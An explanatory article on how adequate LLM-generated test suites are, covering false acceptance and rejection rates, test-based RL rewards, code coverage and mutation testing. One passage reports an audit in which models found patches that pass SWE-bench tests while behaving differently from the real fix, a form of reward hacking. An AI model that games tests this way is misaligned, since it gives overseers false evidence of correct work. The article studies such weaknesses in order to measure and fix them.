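# Measuring the adequacy of test suites written by language models

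## What makes a test suite adequate?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether the results are right. For decades people wrote tests by hand or built tools that searched for inputs mechanically. Large language models now write many tests, and often the programs being tested too. Test results can determine whether a company merges a code change, or which behaviour a training procedure reinforces in the next model. These decisions depend on the tests being adequate, which means that they reject incorrect programs and accept correct ones.

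### Tests, oracles and reference solutions

A test case is an input to a program together with a check on the result. The check, called the oracle, defines the correct result, usually through an assertion or an expected output. In their survey *LLM-Based Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out that real tests also need setup, which can include database contents and login credentials. A test suite is a set of test cases, and a program passes the suite only if it passes every test.

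A test without an oracle can still fail when the program crashes, but it lets any wrong answer through. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) gives the limiting case of an assertion that is always true, which runs on every version of the code and is worth nothing. Models do write tests without oracles. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) trains a model to check bug fixes by writing test code, and the median test had no assertions before training and 11 after.

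A small function for identifying leap years shows most of what can go wrong. In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. For a year `y`, where `%` gives the remainder of a division, the correct function returns True if `y % 400 == 0`, otherwise False if `y % 100 == 0`, otherwise the value of `y % 4 == 0`. Bug B1 omits the century rule and returns only `y % 4 == 0`. Bug B2 excludes all century years, even those divisible by 400, by returning `y % 4 == 0 and y % 100 != 0`.

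Suite S1 checks that 2024 gives True and 2023 gives False. Suite S2 adds two century years to S1, 1900 (False) and 2000 (True). Suite S3 adds to S1 a test that 2100 gives True, because its author mistakenly believed that 2100 will be a leap year.

| Program | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | passes | passes | fails on 2100 |
| B1 | passes | fails on 1900 | passes |
| B2 | passes | fails on 2000 | fails on 2100 |

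S1 does not distinguish the three programs. S2 accepts the correct program and rejects both buggy ones. S3 rejects the correct program and accepts B1, which contains the same mistake that S3's author made. S2 and S3 each reject two of the three programs, so a count of rejections would rate them equally strict. S1's small size is realistic. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 3.1 tests per task in MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python problems, and 105.4 in an extended version, MBPP+.

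A test is valid if every correct program passes it, so the 2100 test is invalid. Nobody can collect every correct program, so in practice testers run the test on a reference solution, a program they trust to be correct, and keep the test if the reference passes. For leap years, checking one correct program is as good as checking them all, because they all return the same answer for every year, so running the correct function once on 2100 shows that the test is wrong.

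Other tasks allow more than one right answer. Liang and colleagues use the example of a function that must return its input in sorted order without modifying the original. If two items have equal sort keys and the requirement doesn't specify which comes first, a test that requires the reference's order will pass on the reference but reject a valid alternative. A test that checks only the returned list will fail to catch a function that also modifies the original.

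References can also be wrong; Zhang cites public bug reports of faulty reference solutions for individual MBPP+ tasks. One defence is to use several reference solutions. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), on DeepMind's system for programming contests, describes running 30 correct solutions on each newly generated input and keeping the input only if all 30 gave the same output. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, collect up to eight human-written solutions per problem and accept the outputs of two that agree on more than 90% of the inputs. (They call these solutions "oracle programs", a different use of "oracle" from the one above.) Checking for agreement helps catch individual mistakes but does little when all the solution writers misread the problem in the same way.

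### False acceptance and false rejection

A suite produces a false acceptance when a wrong program passes it and a false rejection when a correct program fails it. S1 produces two false acceptances, while S3 produces one false rejection and one false acceptance, of B1. Missing tests cause false acceptances, and a bad oracle or an illegitimate input causes false rejections.

False acceptance and false rejection are both common in test suites that people rely on. *AlphaCode* estimated that extra generated tests and filtering cut the false acceptance rate of its dataset from 62% to 4%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports an audit of 731 benchmark tasks in which a model must modify an existing code base. The auditors repaired or removed 480 of them. Some tests contradicted the instructions or required names, files or behaviour that the instructions never mentioned, so they could reject code that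 followed the instructions exactly. Other defects, such as instructions that gave away the solution, were unrelated to false rejection.

Finding out which error has occurred can take manual work. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) adds generated tests to existing contest problems and checks whether solutions that the dataset labels correct still pass. On one problem, the share that passed fell by 7.33 percentage points. Inspection showed that the new test was valid and the failing solutions had a real bug. On two other problems, the new tests caught wrong solutions but also gave correct programs inputs outside the stated limits. The pass rate fell there too, so the drop alone did not show whether the new tests were valid.

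Papers use "false positive" in two opposite senses, and confusing them can reverse the meaning of a result. *AlphaCode*, He and colleagues, and Zhang treat passing as the positive outcome, so they call a wrong program that passes a false positive. Harman and colleagues use the term for a test that fails although the code is right, because they treat a test failure as the positive outcome. This also changes what high precision means. In He and colleagues' paper it means that few wrong programs get through, and in Harman and colleagues' it means that few test failures are false alarms. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025), which introduces a test-writing model named CodeRM, avoids the ambiguity by using the terms False Acceptance Rate and False Rejection Rate.

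### Three uses of generated tests

How much each error matters depends on what the tests are for. The oldest use of automatic test generation is to catch future regressions, which are changes that break something that works today. The generator runs the current program, records what it does, and turns the record into assertions. Harman and colleagues call these hardening tests. They take little effort to write because the program's own output serves as the oracle, but that output may be wrong. If the code base contains B1, a generator that tries the year 2100 will record True and produce exactly the mistaken test in S3. That test passes now and will fail once somebody fixes the function. A test that must pass on the current version cannot expose a bug in that version, a limitation Harman and colleagues call the Regression Only Trap. At Meta, where the first two of them work, engineers review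 each proposed hardening test to confirm that the behaviour it preserves is correct.

To expose a bug that is already in the code, a test must instead fail now, and it must fail because the code is wrong. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for tests that pass on the previous version of a program and fail on a proposed change. Such a failure may mean a bug, or it may mean that the engineer changed the behaviour on purpose. The team took 41 failures to the engineers responsible, who confirmed 8 as real bugs, 4 of them serious enough to cause major failures in production.

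That is a true alarm rate of 19.5%. Harman and colleagues had suggested requiring 80%, arguing that engineers abandon tools that waste their time. But Becker and colleagues judged the burden negligible, since dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes. The trial covered only 41 messages over about six weeks, so it gives little evidence of how patient engineers would be at higher volume. It does show that people can tolerate many false rejections when a human looks at each one and the occasional catch is valuable.

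The third use is grading candidate programs, where human review is least likely. The test writer (the language model that generates the tests) produces the suite before these programs exist. The suite may then be used to grade hundreds of them for a single problem, and none of them can serve as the oracle.

In grading, the effect of bad tests depends on how the verdicts are used. If the aim is to select the best of several candidates, some bad tests may do no harm. CodeRM counts the results of 100 tests as votes, and although its tests were individually worse than those of a much larger model, the combined verdict was better. But if a program must pass every test, a single invalid test like the one for 2100 excludes all correct programs. A higher rejection rate is therefore an improvement only if correct programs are still accepted. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* reports that its model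 rejected 73.0% of incorrect repairs when trained only on examples and 87.4% after reinforcement learning. Acceptance of correct repairs also rose, so the tests had not simply become more likely to reject any repair.

### How a pass becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from test results trains a code model by having it attempt a task, running the test suite on its program, and converting the outcome into a number called the reward. Training then makes highly rewarded answers more likely. According to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi et al., 2026), such execution results are the most faithful reward for code generation whenever a compiler or tests are available. He et al. use the simplest scheme, in which a program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

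A popular method for that last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The model produces a group of answers to the same task, and GRPO scores each answer against the others. If answer *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the answer receives this same advantage, which depends only on the answer's standing relative to the others in its group. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, with a limit on how far a single update can move the model.

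Zhang's experiments use groups of eight answers. If a group for the leap-year task has four correct programs, two copies of B1 and two of B2, S2 gives the correct programs a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct programs get an advantage of +1 and the buggy ones −1. S3 rewards only the two copies of B1. The mean drops to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. B1 then gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and the other six programs, including the correct ones, get −0.58, so training on S3 pushes the model towards B1's bug.

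With S1, all eight programs receive a reward of 1, so each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. *DAPO* (2025) describes a large-scale training system built on the same idea. The system filters out tasks where every sampled answer passes or every one fails, because they waste computation. This is sensible if the test suite is sound, but under S1 the filter would discard the leap-year task as solved even though half the answers were wrong.

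These errors also repeat. Zhang stresses that a fixed suite that accepts a particular wrong program accepts it every time the model produces it, whereas random noise in the reward tends to average out.

### Why adequacy has to be estimated

S2 catches both bugs in the example, but it can still pass an incorrect function. If a programmer remembers the last rule as "divisible by 1,000" instead of 400, the resulting function gets 1900 and 2000 right and passes S2, but gives the wrong answer for 2400. Adding 2400 to the suite catches that mistake but leaves others. An incorrect program can pass any finite list of tests by returning the listed answers for the listed inputs and doing something arbitrary everywhere else.

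The exception is a program with so few possible inputs that the suite can include them all. If a function only has to handle the years 1 to 9999, then 9,999 tests with trustworthy answers are enough to determine whether it is correct. A function of two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, around 3 × 10³⁸. Validity is similarly uncertain when a task permits different right answers, because a test that the reference passes may still fail a correct program that nobody has tried.

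The adequacy of a test suite has to be estimated. Harman and colleagues point out that measuring how many bugs a test misses would take perfect knowledge of what the software should do. Code coverage estimates adequacy indirectly, by measuring how much of a program's code the tests execute. Mutation testing is also indirect. It makes small deliberate changes to the program and checks whether any test fails. A more direct method runs the suite on programs already known to be right or wrong and counts how many it wrongly passes or fails, but the result depends on which wrong programs have been found.

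*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) shows how large that dependence can be. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, language models searched for patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the project's own fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found such patches for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8%. A patch that behaves differently is not always wrong, so these figures are only a guide to false acceptance.

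## How are wrong acceptances and wrong rejections counted?

The direct way to count a test suite's errors is to run it on programs already known to be correct or incorrect and compare its verdicts with the known answers. Programming contest sites have many such programs because they keep old submissions with the judge's verdicts. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 1.72 million of these submissions to check one collection of generated tests.

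### Rates for a whole suite

Let *a* be the share of correct programs that a suite accepts, and *f* the share of wrong programs that it accepts. A perfect suite has *a* = 1 and *f* = 0. The fault-detection rate is 1 − *f*. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct. Youden's index, which comes from the assessment of medical tests, is *J* = *a* − *f*.

Papers use other names for the same ratios. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, reports *a* as the true positive rate and 1 − *f* as the true negative rate. The paper by He et al. uses the name "recall" for *a* and also reports precision.

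On the correct leap-year function and its two buggy versions, B1 and B2, the three suites score as follows.

| Suite | *a* | *f* | Fault detection (1 − *f*) | Precision | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| S2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |

S3 scores higher than S1 on fault detection only because it rejects B2, and it rejects B2 for a correct answer. The one test S3 adds to S1 is invalid: it expects True for 2100, and B2 correctly returns False. Without that test, S3 is identical to S1 and detects nothing. A fault-detection rate should therefore be reported with *a*, since a suite that rejects every program has a fault-detection rate of 100%.

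*J* combines the two. It is 0 for a suite that accepts everything, rejects everything, or accepts programs at random, because *a* and *f* are then equal. S3's negative value means that passing S3 is evidence that a program is wrong. *J* weights the two errors equally, though they may not do equal harm in training.

Precision has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how many of the candidates were correct to begin with. If π is that share,

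precision = π*a* / (π*a* + (1 − π)*f*).

A suite with *a* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 has a precision of 90% when half the candidates are correct. If a weaker model writes the candidates and only a tenth are correct, its precision falls to 50%. The proportion of correct candidates does not affect *a* or *f*, although *f* depends on which wrong candidates are in the pool.

Precision can also be good when *a* is poor. *CodeContests-O* (2026) measured He and colleagues' HardTests collection and found that it rejected 89.17% of wrong solutions but accepted only 68.06% of correct ones, which gives a *J* of about 0.57. With equal numbers of correct and wrong candidates, precision would still be 86%, even though nearly a third of the correct solutions fail. The measurement comes from a paper that presents a rival dataset, so an independent measurement would be useful.

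### From single tests to a suite

All of these rates describe suites, but papers on test generation often report validity per test. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, define the validity rate as the share of generated tests that pass on the reference solution. They asked three models to write tests from a task description, without showing them a solution. Between 35% and 70% of the tests were valid when the model wrote each one in a single step. When the model sampled several versions of each test and kept the most frequent, the range was 51% to 77%. Filtering the tests further by checking them against candidate programs raised the range to 84% to 91%.

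A valid test may still not reveal a bug. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) counts a test as bug-revealing if it is valid and the program under test gives a different output from the reference. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, 75.6% of 1,039 checkable tests were valid, and 134 revealed a bug. Roughly 254 were invalid, nearly twice the number that revealed a bug.

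Invalid tests do more damage in a suite than their share suggests, because a program has to pass every test. Suppose each test is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, and a wrong test rejects every correct program. A suite of *n* tests then accepts a correct program with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each test has an error rate of *e* = 0.02 and errors are independent, a suite of *n* = 50 tests accepts a correct program with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The suite therefore rejects a correct program almost two times out of three, even though 98% of its tests are valid. To accept correct programs 95% of the time, a 50-test suite would need an error rate of about 0.1% per test. Taherkhani and colleagues reached 84% to 91% valid tests after filtering, and at those rates a suite of only ten tests would accept a correct program between 17% and 39% of the time.

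These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. If a test writer misreads 2% of problems, gets every test wrong on those, and makes no mistakes elsewhere, the validity rate is still 98%, but now 98% of the suites accept correct programs. On the misread problems, no correct program can pass. For a given validity rate, clustering errors by problem raises the average *a* and concentrates wrong rejections in fewer problems.

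The tests of CodeContests, the dataset that DeepMind released with AlphaCode, show both effects. Each problem has 101 tests on average, most of them made by mechanically changing existing inputs. Wang and colleagues found that only 67.1% of the tests stay within the input limits stated in the problem. The harm from the others varies by problem, whereas practically no correct program would pass on any problem if each illegal input independently rejected correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, citing Wang and colleagues, reports that the tests reject nearly all correct submissions for more than 4,000 problems, roughly a third of the collection. For the remaining problems, illegal inputs are rarer or do less harm, since several correct programs may treat an illegal input in the same way. AlphaCode's own estimate of 4% false acceptance for this dataset covers only *f*,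 so it does not reflect these wrong rejections.

An average over problems can hide this kind of failure, so Wang and colleagues also count the problems whose tests meet minimums for both *a* and 1 − *f*. About twice as many problems met these minimums with their replacement tests as with the original tests.

### Why correct programs fail

The simplest cause is a wrong expected output, as in S3. This is common when a model has to supply both the input and the expected output. Taherkhani and colleagues had two graduate students classify 100 invalid tests, and a third settled disagreements (the first two agreed on 79%). In 28 of the tests, the model expected behaviour that the task never requested, such as sorting a list in place when the description only asked for a sorted list to be returned. The model misunderstood the logic in 15 and misread edge cases in 12. Another 19 called a library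 function wrongly, so the test was broken. Unclear task descriptions explained 12, and the remaining 14 were split evenly between inputs outside the stated limits and mismatched output formats.

Test generators for contest problems can avoid many of these mistakes by running human solutions to get the expected outputs. A team at Meta and Inria did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, because it needed tests that reliably rejected wrong programs before it could train models to write fast ones. For each CodeContests problem, a language model wrote ten programs that each generated 15 inputs. The team then ran these inputs through up to ten human solutions labeled "correct" and kept a set of 15 if at least two solutions agreed on every output.

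Requiring only two solutions to agree is a weak check when eight others may disagree. The team examined a random sample of 300 problems, of which 257 received new tests. Averaged over those 257, *f* fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, and *a* fell from 99.99% to 89.98%. *J* dropped from 0.917 to 0.879, so by that measure the additional tests made the suites slightly worse. The comparison favors the original tests, though, because the team had already discarded any "correct" solution that failed them, which guaranteed that *a* would start near 100%.

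Adding tests can lower *a* and *f* but cannot raise them, because a program that fails a suite also fails every larger suite that contains it. The exceptions were two problems where *a* rose because run times vary and a few solutions that had timed out finished on the second attempt. The losses were again uneven. *a* did not change on 121 problems. On the 134 where it fell, the median loss was 6.4 percentage points, but it fell by more than 50 points on 20 of them.

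To find out why, the team inspected individual problems from a separate set of 50. Five of them cover most of what can happen.

| Problem | *f* before → after | *a* before → after | *J* before → after | What inspection found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train/103 | 32.91% → 0% | 100% → 98.28% | 0.67 → 0.98 | New edge cases caught 26 wrong solutions |
| train/20 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 92.67% | 1.00 → 0.93 | Valid tests exposed bugs in "correct" solutions |
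| train/67 | 5.26% → 0% | 100% → 11.76% | 0.95 → 0.12 | Inputs too large for most correct solutions |
| train/97 | 27.59% → 0% | 100% → 48.00% | 0.72 → 0.48 | An input broke the stated limits |
| train/86 | 6.66% → 0.14% | 100% → 48.19% | 0.93 → 0.48 | Some inputs broke the limits or were ambiguous |

Of the 17 correct solutions to train/67, 15 failed the enlarged suite, mostly because they ran out of time. The other two passed, which is the minimum the agreement rule requires. A timeout can be a correct rejection, because the time limit in a contest is part of the task. Wang and colleagues include large inputs to catch programs that use a sound method but run far too slowly. On train/67, however, the solutions had all finished the original tests, and the team judged that the new inputs needed too much computation for a check of correctness.

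Illegal inputs caused many of the wrong rejections on train/97 and train/86. Wang and colleagues give the example of topological sorting, which lists the nodes of a directed graph so that every arrow points forwards. If the graph contains a cycle, no such list exists. A program written for graphs without cycles may then print anything or crash, and whatever the reference prints becomes the expected output. Such tests also reject wrong programs, which makes them look useful. On train/97, *f* fell from 27.59% to zero, but 13 of 25 correct solutions failed. As with S3, measuring only fault detection would have made this look like a success.

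Human problem setters make this mistake too. Wang and colleagues mention a faulty test in the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main international contest for university teams. To address this, they have a second model write a validator, a program that checks each input against the limits in the problem statement and reports any violation to the model that generates the inputs. They run the validator on the sample inputs in the statement, which reveals if it is too strict, but they have no automatic way to detect a validator that overlooks one of the limits.

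The last source of false rejections is tasks with several right answers. For example, many graphs have more than one valid topological order. The usual solution is a checker, a small program that decides whether an output is acceptable instead of comparing it with a stored one. Wang and colleagues generate checkers for the problems that need them. The Meta and Inria team kept fixed outputs and tried to remove ambiguous problems, which is simpler but shrinks the dataset.

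### When the label is wrong

On train/20 the rates make the original tests look better than the enlarged suite, although the enlarged suite is more accurate. The original tests had *a* = 1 and *f* = 0, and the new tests lowered *a* without catching any programs from the wrong pool. But the solutions they rejected had real bugs and had been mislabeled as correct. Once those solutions are moved to the wrong pool, the enlarged suite has *a* = 1 and *f* = 0. The original suite had been accepting wrong programs, and the rates didn't show it because the labels contained the same mistakes.

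The meaning of a low *a* therefore depends on how much one trusts the labels. *AetherCode* treats *a* as a measure of whether the tests are correct. *CodeHacker* (2026), which generates tests designed to break existing contest solutions, instead takes an *a* well below 100% to imply that the new test has exposed solutions the original judge wrongly accepted. That interpretation is right for train/20 but would be badly wrong for train/67. Since *a* alone doesn't show which reading applies, it helps to check which solutions fail. If a few unusual solutions fail several different tests, the solutions are probably at fault, whereas a single test that fails a large share of all solutions labelled correct is suspect.

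Nobody can inspect thousands of problems by hand, so the Meta and Inria team turned this reasoning into a three-step rule with a fixed budget.

1. **Tests.** The rule removes a generated test if more than 20% of the correct solutions time out on it, starting with the worst and stopping at a quarter of the problem's generated tests. It then removes tests on which more than 40% of the correct solutions crash or give a wrong output, up to 30% of those remaining. The original tests always stay.
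2. **Solutions.** It drops "correct" solutions that still fail the remaining tests, and "wrong" solutions that now pass them.
3. **Problems.** It keeps a problem only if no more than 25% of its correct solutions have been lost, at least five remain, and the suite accepts less than 5% of the original wrong solutions.

The last condition uses the original pool of wrong solutions. Otherwise, a problem could look clean only because step 2 deleted the programs that its tests failed to catch. Train/20 and train/103 are well within the budget. Train/67, train/86 and train/97 exceed it, and a problem like these is kept only if removing bad tests brings back enough correct solutions. Together, the filters removed 867 of 3,928 problems.

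The rule depends on the size of a loss, not its cause. A faulty test that wrongly rejects 20% of correct solutions stays below every threshold, so it remains in the suite. Step 2 then discards the solutions that fail it, which brings the measured *a* back to 100% even though the test still rejects any new program that works the same way. Conversely, the rule will probably remove a valid test that exposes a bug shared by most of the "correct" solutions. The team concedes that telling these cases apart would require analysing which groups of solutions fail which groups of tests.

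The team then compared reinforcement learning with and without the extra correctness tests, using 1,000 of the filtered problems. On 302 held-out problems, 43.5% of the programs generated by Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, were correct after training with the original tests, compared with 46.7% after training with the extra ones. Repeated runs suggest that chance differences between two trainings of this model stay within about 2 points, so the gain is probably real. Two larger models gained 1.6 and 1.7 points.

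It is less clear how far that result applies to correctness in general. The held-out problems came with generated tests of the same kind, so the models trained on such tests may have had an advantage. On LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark whose tests the team did not change, all three models scored 1.1 to 2.0 points lower when trained with the extra tests. With only a few hundred problems, differences that small could easily be noise. Both sides of the comparison also used problems that had already been through the filter, so the experiment doesn't show whether 25% was a sensible budget.

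## What does code coverage show?

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that its tests execute. Measuring it requires only the program and its tests, so it can be used for most software, where nobody has a set of known buggy programs to run the tests on.

### Statements, branches and conditions

The computer scientist John Regehr defines a coverage metric as a function that maps each execution of a program to a set of targets. A suite's score is the number of targets its tests reach, divided by the number of targets in the program. The common metrics differ in what they count as a target:

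statement coverage = statements executed / all executable statements

branch coverage = branches taken / all branches

modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) = conditions shown to affect their decision independently / all conditions

Here is the correct leap-year function with its lines numbered.

```
1  def is_leap(y):
2      if y % 400 == 0:
3          return True
4      if y % 100 == 0:
5          return False
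6      return y % 4 == 0
```

Line 1 only defines the function, so there are five statements to cover. Each of the two `if` statements has a true branch and a false branch, which makes four branches. An input of 2000 executes lines 2 and 3, 1900 executes lines 2, 4 and 5, and 2024 executes lines 2, 4 and 6. Together, these inputs reach every statement and branch. S1, which tests 2024 and 2023, reaches only lines 2, 4 and 6, so it covers 60% of the statements and 50% of the branches.

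Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) comes from aviation, where the software standard DO-178B requires it for the most safety-critical programs. A decision is a true-or-false expression such as `A or B`, and A and B are its conditions. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) uses this expression to show what branch coverage can miss. One test with only A true and another with both conditions false make the decision true once and false once, but both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten B and written just `A`. MC/DC requires, for each condition, a pair of tests in which changing that condition alone changes the outcome. The first two tests are such a pair for A, and adding a third test with only B true provides a pair for B.

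The leap-year rule also fits into a single decision:

`return y % 400 == 0 or (y % 4 == 0 and y % 100 != 0)`

The years 2000 and 1900 differ only in the first condition and give different answers. The same is true of 2024 and 2023 for the second condition, and of 2024 and 1900 for the third. Full MC/DC therefore needs one year of each of these four kinds, which S2 happens to have.

| Years tested | Statements | Branches | MC/DC, one-line version |
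|---|---|---|---|
| S1: 2024, 2023 | 60% | 50% | 1 of 3 |
| S3: 2024, 2023, 2100 | 80% | 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 2000, 1900, 2024 | 100% | 100% | 2 of 3 |
| S2: 2024, 2023, 1900, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |

MC/DC requires at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions, whereas testing every combination takes up to 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues mention avionics code with more than 36 conditions in one expression. At 100 tests a second, testing all the combinations of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years.

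Model-written tests often leave the kind of gap that MC/DC exposes. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models write 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions. In one of their examples, a guard checks whether a text is null (missing) or empty. Testing it with an empty text and an ordinary one is enough for complete branch coverage, but MC/DC would also require a null. Across the study, the tests that ran successfully supplied a null in only 34.8% of the cases where one was applicable.

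### How a tool records coverage

Coverage.py, a tool for Python programs, monitors the interpreter while the tests run and records the file and number of each line that executes. For branches, it records pairs of line numbers for lines that run one after the other. Calling the leap-year function on 2000 produces the pair (2, 3), and calling it on 1900 produces (2, 4) and (4, 5). After the run, the tool gets the list of executable lines from the compiled program and works out the possible branches from the program's syntax. It then reports as missing any of these lines or branches that it did not record.

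Because the pairs link one line to another, this method misses choices made within a line. A single call with any year therefore gives the one-line version of the function 100% coverage. The method also doesn't record what the test did with the function's result.

### Executed but not checked

Suppose a test calls the function on 2000, 1900 and 2024 and asserts only that each result `is not None`. The test reaches 100% statement and branch coverage, but B1 and B2 both pass it because they return True or False for every year. A test writer rewarded only for coverage would have no reason to write a stronger assertion.

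With the correct expected answers, the three calls catch both bugs, as S2 does, and coverage stays at 100%. But the function still passes if line 6 becomes `return True`, which makes it wrong for every year not divisible by 4. A test on 2023 would catch this error but would not increase statement or branch coverage, so a tester working from the coverage report would see no need for it.

Coverage shows which lines no test executed, and those lines can't have been checked. For example, S1 never reaches line 5, so changing what that line returns would not change S1's verdict. When a test does execute a line, coverage doesn't show whether the line's result was checked.

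Weak assertions are common in practice. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) classifies 8,796 assertions written by coding agents, which are models that edit and run code on their own, and finds that between 14.87% and 19.84% are basic sanity checks, such as "not None" or "has the right type". *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) puts the share of weak assertions in agents' tests at 14.63%, and finds a smaller difference from human-written tests than the researchers had expected. However, its broad definition counts every `assertTrue` as weak, even though `assertTrue(is_leap(2000))` checks for the exact answer a leap-year function should return.

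Shi and colleagues tested the assertions more directly by changing a function's return value and checking whether an assertion failed. Where the tests reached the changed code, they detected 84.2% of the changed return values. They did much worse when the change affected data inside a returned object. In one group of such changes, assertions caught only 53 of 163.

A failing test can raise coverage, because a coverage tool may still count the code that ran before the assertion failed as covered. In the same study, 623 tests failed because they expected behavior that contradicted the reference program. In the table above, S3 scores higher than S1 because S3's mistaken test for 2100 executes line 5 and then fails on the correct answer.

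### The gap in the MUTGEN study

*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far coverage and mutation score can diverge on the same tests. Its system, MUTGEN, shows a model the mutants that existing tests failed to kill and asks for tests that kill them. The researchers ran it on 204 Java methods, 104 from the HumanEval-Java benchmark and 100 from solutions to medium and hard LeetCode problems. The comparison included EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for tests mechanically, and the same model (Llama 3.3 70B) without mutation feedback.

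| Tests from | Methods | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | HumanEval-Java | 95.6% | 93.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama without feedback | HumanEval-Java | 96.2% | 92.8% | 77.9% |
| MUTGEN | HumanEval-Java | 98.3% | 95.8% | 89.5% |
| EvoSuite | LeetCode | 99.0% | 98.9% | 58.9% |
| Llama without feedback | LeetCode | 96.3% | 92.7% | 69.9% |
| MUTGEN | LeetCode | 98.4% | 94.8% | 89.1% |

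On the LeetCode methods, EvoSuite had the highest coverage and the lowest mutation score. The differences in coverage were not statistically significant, because coverage of most methods was close to 100% whichever approach produced the tests. When several suites are that close to full coverage, it can't be used to rank them.

The study's most striking figure is a mutation score of 4% for tests with 100% line and branch coverage. The abstract attributes this to "some test suites", but the text identifies only one method, number 81 in HumanEval-Java. This is an extreme case, since the model's tests without feedback had average mutation scores of 70% to 78%. The team also widened the gap between coverage and mutation score by dropping any method on which both EvoSuite and MUTGEN killed every mutant, which removed 56 of the original 160 HumanEval-Java methods. A low mutation score is not a count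 of missed bugs, and whether coverage or mutation score predicts the detection of real bugs is a separate question.

One of the study's examples shows how a mutant survives in code that the tests execute. A method that validates dates rejects a day in April if `day < 1`. The mutant changes this to `day <= 1`, so it wrongly rejects 1 April. The model's tests tended to use day 0, which both versions reject, and days from 2 upwards, which both versions treat the same way. Only a test on 1 April can distinguish the two versions, but the tests execute the line with or without it.

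After four rounds of feedback, 178 of the 3,044 mutants had survived. For 74 of these, no test had executed the changed code. Wang, Xu and colleagues explain that the code was unreachable or that the model could not find an input that reached it. A coverage report would at least identify those places. For the other 104, tests executed the changed code and still passed. The researchers suggest that many of these changes affect a value that matters little to the program's behaviour, so the model does not work out how to expose the difference. They examined only some of the cases, and a few of the surviving mutants may be equivalent to the original program, in which case no valid test could kill them.

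The faulty leap-year function with `return True` on line 6 is a standard kind of mutant. Of the 54 such mutants produced from HumanEval-Java, 7 survived all four rounds even though tests had executed the altered line.

### Why measure it anyway?

Measuring coverage takes little computation because it needs only one run of the tests. On recent versions of Python, Coverage.py can also stop tracking a line once it has executed, which keeps the slowdown small. Its *FAQ and other help* lists this faster method as the default from Python 3.14. Mutation testing takes more computation because it runs tests against altered copies of the program. The MUTGEN study used an average of 11 or 19 copies per method, depending on the dataset.

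Coverage can also be measured without a pool of buggy programs. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 code changes that five coding agents had proposed to real Java and Python projects. Compared with the projects' existing tests, the agents' tests raised coverage of the changed code by an average of 15.6 percentage points in Java and 9.6 in Python. But among the changes that included both code and tests, only 35.9% in Java and 22.5% in Python increased coverage at all. The tests in the other changes may still be useful, but they did not execute any changed code that the existing tests had missed.

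A coverage report is most useful for listing the lines that the tests missed. Ned Batchelder, who wrote coverage.py and knows its blind spots well, still recommends statement coverage in *Flaws in coverage measurement* as a measure of what the tests leave out. In the runs that *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) describes, agents repeatedly ran and repaired their tests without measuring coverage, so they learned whether the suite passed but not which parts of the program it never reached.

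How a tester fills a coverage gap also matters. Under DO-178B, engineers write tests from the requirements and only then measure coverage. An unexecuted line means either that a test is missing or that the program contains code no requirement calls for. Engineers go back to the requirements to write any missing test. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that people who write tests from the code tend to accept its actual output as the expected result. Such tests raise coverage just as well, but they have the same weakness as hardening tests.

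### Behaviour the program lacks

S1 covers 60% of the correct function but 100% of B1, which consists of the single statement `return y % 4 == 0`. The coverage report for B1 cannot list the century rule as untested because B1 has no line for it.

*Understanding Your Coverage Data* (Google Testing Blog, 2008) describes a program that calls a function which can report success, a fatal error or a recoverable error. The program handles the fatal error but has a bug: it treats the recoverable error as success. Tests for success and the fatal error reach 100% coverage without exposing the bug. Only a test for the recoverable error exposes it, but that test looks redundant because it adds no coverage.

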